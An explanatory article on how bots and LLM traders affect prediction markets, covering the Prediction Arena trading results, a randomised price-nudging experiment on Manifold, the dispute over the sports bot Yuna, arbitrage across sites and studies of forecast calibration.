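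*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own trading record, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting balance.

Accuracy mattered. In the first 34 days, the model with the smallest loss, a version of Grok 4.20, won 51.9% of its settled positions and lost 4.4% of its money. The worst model won 15.4% and lost 26.8%. The amount of research a model did was not clearly related to its results. Part of the loss came from trading costs. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents on a share that pays a dollar, and Zhang and colleagues valued every position at the lower price. Stronger models have since replaced these six,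 and Manifold's markets have different traders and costs, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about LLM bots there.

From 9 February the models also had real money to trade on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets. One made no trades. The results of the other five show how little the share of winning bets can reveal about profit:

| Model | Trades | Settled positions won | Return |
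|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |

Grok won most of its bets but lost more money than GLM-4.7, which won about one in ten. This can happen because the profit on a bet depends on the price paid. A trader who buys shares at 90 cents and wins 80% of the time loses money, while one who buys at 5 cents and wins 10% of the time doubles their money. The amount staked also matters. When the models on Kalshi added to a position they already held, some were right more than 80% of the time and others less than 40%.

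## What bots do to prices, liquidity and agreement with other sites

A bot that bets against a wrong price pushes it towards the bot's own estimate. On its *Calibration* page, which covers the site's track record, Manifold argues that experts who know better than the market can make money by correcting it. In the best test of that argument, Rasooly and Rozzi moved hundreds of Manifold's prices at random and recorded how far other traders moved them back.

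### Small errors that lasted

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi took 817 yes-or-no markets and let chance decide what to do in each. They bought YES until the price rose by 5 points, bought NO until it fell by 5 points, or left the market alone. Every market had at least 10 traders, had been open for at least a week and cost no more than 200 mana to move by 5 points. Their bets opened a gap of 10 points between the two groups of markets they had pushed. It closed slowly:

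| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups, in points | Reversion (share of the gap undone) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The last figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where an old bet could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap after 60 days was 5.9 points. Rasooly and Rozzi had guessed in their preregistered plan that the gap would shrink to about 3 points within a week.

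Bots could trade in all of these markets. Rasooly and Rozzi write that bots do "a large portion" of the trading on Manifold, but they give no figure and did not separate bots' trades from people's, so their result describes all traders together. Fast bots can respond to a bet within seconds, but the first hourly price reading after the bets still showed a gap of about 10 points, so these bots can have undone very little of the bets' effect on average.

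Bots had little to gain from correcting the small errors in the experiment. In a market with 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares in its pool, a bot that returns the price from 55% to 50% spends about 95 mana on 201 NO shares. If 50% is the right probability, its expected profit is 5 mana, then worth five cents as a charitable donation, and it may wait months for the market to resolve. Correcting a 10-point error in the same market has an expected profit of about 21 mana. Because the profit grows roughly with the square of the error, a bot with limited mana does better to look for large errors, which the experiment did not test.

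Prices recovered faster in busier markets. The table shows reversion after a week, with a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of seeing at least so large a difference if the two groups did not really differ:

| Feature of the market | Reversion where it was higher | Reversion where it was lower | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
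| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

A bot that follows every new bet on the site can detect a price jump in a quiet market as easily as in a busy one. If such bots had done most of the correcting, quiet markets should have recovered nearly as well as busy ones. They did not, which suggests that much of the correction depended on traders already interested in the question, although bots may also have avoided quiet markets on purpose.

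Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations offer a reason why traders leave part of an error standing. In the basic version, 11 cautious traders with different beliefs and 100 mana each respond to a 5-point jump, and they undo only 40% of it. With 61 traders the figure is 82%. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. If π is a trader's own estimate, p is the price and λ is the weight that the trader gives to the price, the trader's revised estimate is

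λp + (1 − λ)π.

The 11 traders undo 16% of the jump when λ is 0.8 and none of it when λ is 1, because everyone then accepts the new price. A bot that takes its probabilities from a bookmaker gives Manifold's price no weight, so in this model it corrects the jump better than a person who half trusts the price. A bot whose language model sees the market price before making its estimate may behave more like the person.

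Real money did not clearly change the result. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used Sweepcash, Manifold's redeemable currency. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 to avoid suspicion, because their first paper was already circulating. The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of 42%. Prices reverted faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and its markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, reversion was 43% with Sweepcash and 51% with mana.

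### The bots' share of trading

The closest measure of bots' share of trading on Manifold is Chen and colleagues' average of 17% to 20% of purchases. It does not measure the mana spent, and the average can include markets where bots made nearly all the purchases.

Trading is much more concentrated on Polymarket. *How much of Polymarket is bots?*, an analysis by the data vendor Bitquery, covers all 2.3 million wallets that have traded there. About 1 in 200 of them place orders in every hour of the day, and these wallets make more than 60% of trades. Polymarket's traders are trying to earn dollars, so these figures are a poor guide to Manifold.

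### The dispute over Yuna

The loudest complaints about bots on Manifold came from sports markets, where the bot Yuna traded on bookmakers' odds. Yuna's own operator led the case against it, and opened a market on whether Manifold would ban bots from taking (trading immediately at the available price) on sports questions, or at least let each question's author ban them from doing so. Bots could then only post limit orders and wait for other traders to fill them.

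The operator's argument was partly about the size of bets. A bookmaker accepts a large bet at slightly unfavourable odds, whereas on Manifold a large bet moves the price against the person making it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and somebody spends 1,000 mana on YES in the 1,000-share market. They get 1,500 shares, push the price to 80% and can expect to lose 250 mana. A taking bot then spends 500 mana on NO, returns the price to 50% and can expect to gain the same 250. If a bot had already posted a large enough offer of NO at 55%, the bettor would have received about 1,827 shares and could have expected to lose only 86 mana.

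Taking bots can also help patient bettors. Another user, Gen, noted that they can make many small bets and let the bot restore the price after each one. In the example, a bettor who stakes 105.5 mana at a time pays an average of 0.525 mana per share and can expect to lose about 48 mana for every 1,000 mana bet. Gen considered this poor liquidity, and the method is hard to use during a match, when the right price keeps changing.

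The operator also argued that taking bots make the site less enjoyable, because people come back if they sometimes find a badly priced question, and these bots find it first. The operator expected sports markets to attract the most people if bots could only be makers, fewer with no bots, and the fewest under the existing rules.

Several users defended Yuna on grounds of accuracy. BDStraw, who bet on sports daily, thought suppressing the best and fastest information for the sake of user engagement would set a bad precedent. Another user, dglid, quoted Manifold's aim of producing forecasts that companies and individuals could use to make decisions, which requires accuracy. The operator replied that every bookmaker already publishes accurate sports odds, and that Manifold needed active users more. Another objection was that the complaint applied to any profitable bot, and was only more visible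 in sports because so many sports markets open and resolve within days.

Some question authors reported losing human traders. One who ran NBA markets said the only bettors were sometimes two bots, Yuna and Ithaca. Manifold gave authors no bonus for bots' bets, so these markets no longer paid for themselves. Another user posted a picture of a cricket market full of Yuna's bets and argued that the loss of traders would lead to further losses, since bets by several people would have brought the market more views. BDStraw conceded that these reports seemed to show that Yuna was bad for Manifold. Others welcomed the extra trading from the bots.

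Nobody in the discussion compared participation in similar markets with and without Yuna, so the reports show that some authors were unhappy but not how many people the bot drove away. The operator wanted an optional ban on taking partly to see which markets did better. That comparison would have been imperfect, because authors who banned taking might have written and promoted their questions differently from other authors. Cutting the liquidity subsidy wherever an author banned taking, as one person suggested, would have made the comparison even less reliable.

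The operator's market would resolve NO if Manifold made neither change before 2025. Its price was 9% on 17 December 2024. The February 2026 documentation lists no such option, so the proposal appears to have failed. However, Manifold appears to have removed the API trade fee, making orders cheaper to post.

### Copying prices from other sites

Yuna's bets moved Manifold's prices closer to the bookmakers' odds, but the bets were not arbitrage because winnings in mana could not cover a loss in dollars.

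Rasooly and Rozzi reasoned that Manifold's prices could drift away from those of similar markets elsewhere because Manifold does not exchange mana for dollars. Suppose that YES costs 0.50 mana on Manifold and $0.60 on Polymarket. A trader who wants a safe profit would buy 100 YES shares on Manifold for 50 mana and 100 NO shares on Polymarket for $40, ignoring the trades' effect on prices. If the event happens, the trader gains 50 mana and loses $40, and the mana cannot make up for the lost dollars. If it doesn't, the trader loses 50 mana and gains $60.

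The trader can still copy the price by buying YES on Manifold alone, trusting that Polymarket's 60% is closer to the truth than Manifold's 50%. If Polymarket's price is right, the bet has a good expected profit but still loses four times in ten.

Sweepcash briefly made true arbitrage possible. A trader could have bought the same pair of shares for $0.90 and received $1 if the share on the other site won, or $0.95 if the Manifold share won, because Manifold charged 5% on withdrawals. With that fee, gaps of less than about 5 points would not have guaranteed a profit. Manifold announced the end of Sweepcash on 13 February 2025, five months after announcing its introduction.

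Arbitrage is a large business where all the money is in dollars. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, cites an estimate of about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. DL News puts the top three wallets' share at $4.2 million.

Manifold's link with Metaculus is looser still. People on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of trading shares, so a Manifold trader can't buy anything there to offset a bet. David Glidden built MetaculusBot, which copied some Metaculus questions to Manifold and gave traders a published forecast to bet towards, by hand or by program. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* used these copied questions to compare the two sites' accuracy. Rasooly and Rozzi cite that comparison and describe Manifold's scores as comparable to Metaculus's but slightly worse.

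In the field experiment, about 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. Prices in those markets reverted by 47% in a week, against 23% in the others. Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted such a difference, because a trader who can consult an outside forecast has less reason to learn from Manifold's price. The evidence for the difference is weak, since chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in ten (p = 0.096).

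Even a firmer result would not prove that bots were responsible. Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random which prices to push, but not which questions appeared on Metaculus. Questions that appear on both sites may interest more people, and busier markets recovered faster. A person can also look up a Metaculus forecast as easily as a program can. Manifold's public records mark orders placed through the API, so a researcher could check whether the correcting trades were among them.

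### Agreement is not confirmation

When Manifold's traders copy another site, the two sites agree more closely, but a reader who checks both learns no more than from the original alone. Suppose the forecasts on two sites each typically miss the best available estimate by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two forecasts then typically misses by about 7 points, because some of the errors cancel. If one site copies the other, the average still typically misses by 10 points. Any mistake at the source also appears on Manifold, where it looks like independent confirmation. Copying still helps people who read only Manifold if the source's forecasts are more accurate.

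The same problem complicates tests of AI forecasters. According to *The copier line*, half of the 500 questions in each round of the benchmark ForecastBench come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER. The prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a model could do well on these questions by just repeating that price.

Broad studies of accuracy cannot settle what bots contribute either, because the prices they measure come from people and bots together. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published the largest of these studies in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. They analysed about a million resolved questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi, over periods from hours to years. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, and this broad pattern held across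 the platforms, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026). *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky 2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, reports that some subjects were exceptions, with forecasts too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

Good calibration can even coexist with having nothing to say. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a sport without draws, in which half of all teams win. A market that puts every team at 50% has perfect calibration and is useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, which separates into three parts:

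Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Here resolution means how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, not the settling of a market. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall. The useless market scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A market that gives each predicted winner a 100% chance and is wrong 1% of the time has slightly worse calibration, but its score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01.

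Decker also found that prediction markets consistently beat the other available forecasts, except sports betting odds. This supports Yuna's operator on one point, that a prediction market copying a bookmaker's odds is unlikely to provide more information about a match than the odds themselves.

Expertium (2026) used the API to collect resolved yes-or-no markets from Manifold alone for *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*. Prices were about 8 points too high on average three days after the markets opened, and the error shrank to about 1 point three days before they resolved. Markets with little trading did only slightly better than a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability. Accuracy improved with volume, mostly over the first 1,000 mana of trading, and stopped improving beyond about 10,000.

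Of the 100 topics examined, markets tagged "metaculus" had the highest skill score shortly before resolution, at 0.79, while sports markets scored 0.52. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the average probability. An outside forecast may have helped the Metaculus markets, but their questions may also have been easier to predict by then, whereas a match can remain uncertain until it ends.

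These results are provisional. Expertium had excluded markets that attracted fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, but nobody could have known which markets those would be when the early prices were set. After a reader pointed this out, Expertium agreed and decided to withdraw the post for revision. The problem was hard to fix because Manifold replaces a market's planned closing date with the actual one when the market resolves early.

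In Expertium's data, markets with more trading tend to have better forecasts, but the trading may not be the cause, since people choose which questions to trade. Decker got around this problem by studying chance wins on Polymarket. Traders who win a bet put much of the money into other markets they already follow, so a chance win in one market sends extra money to others. In the short run, that extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy.
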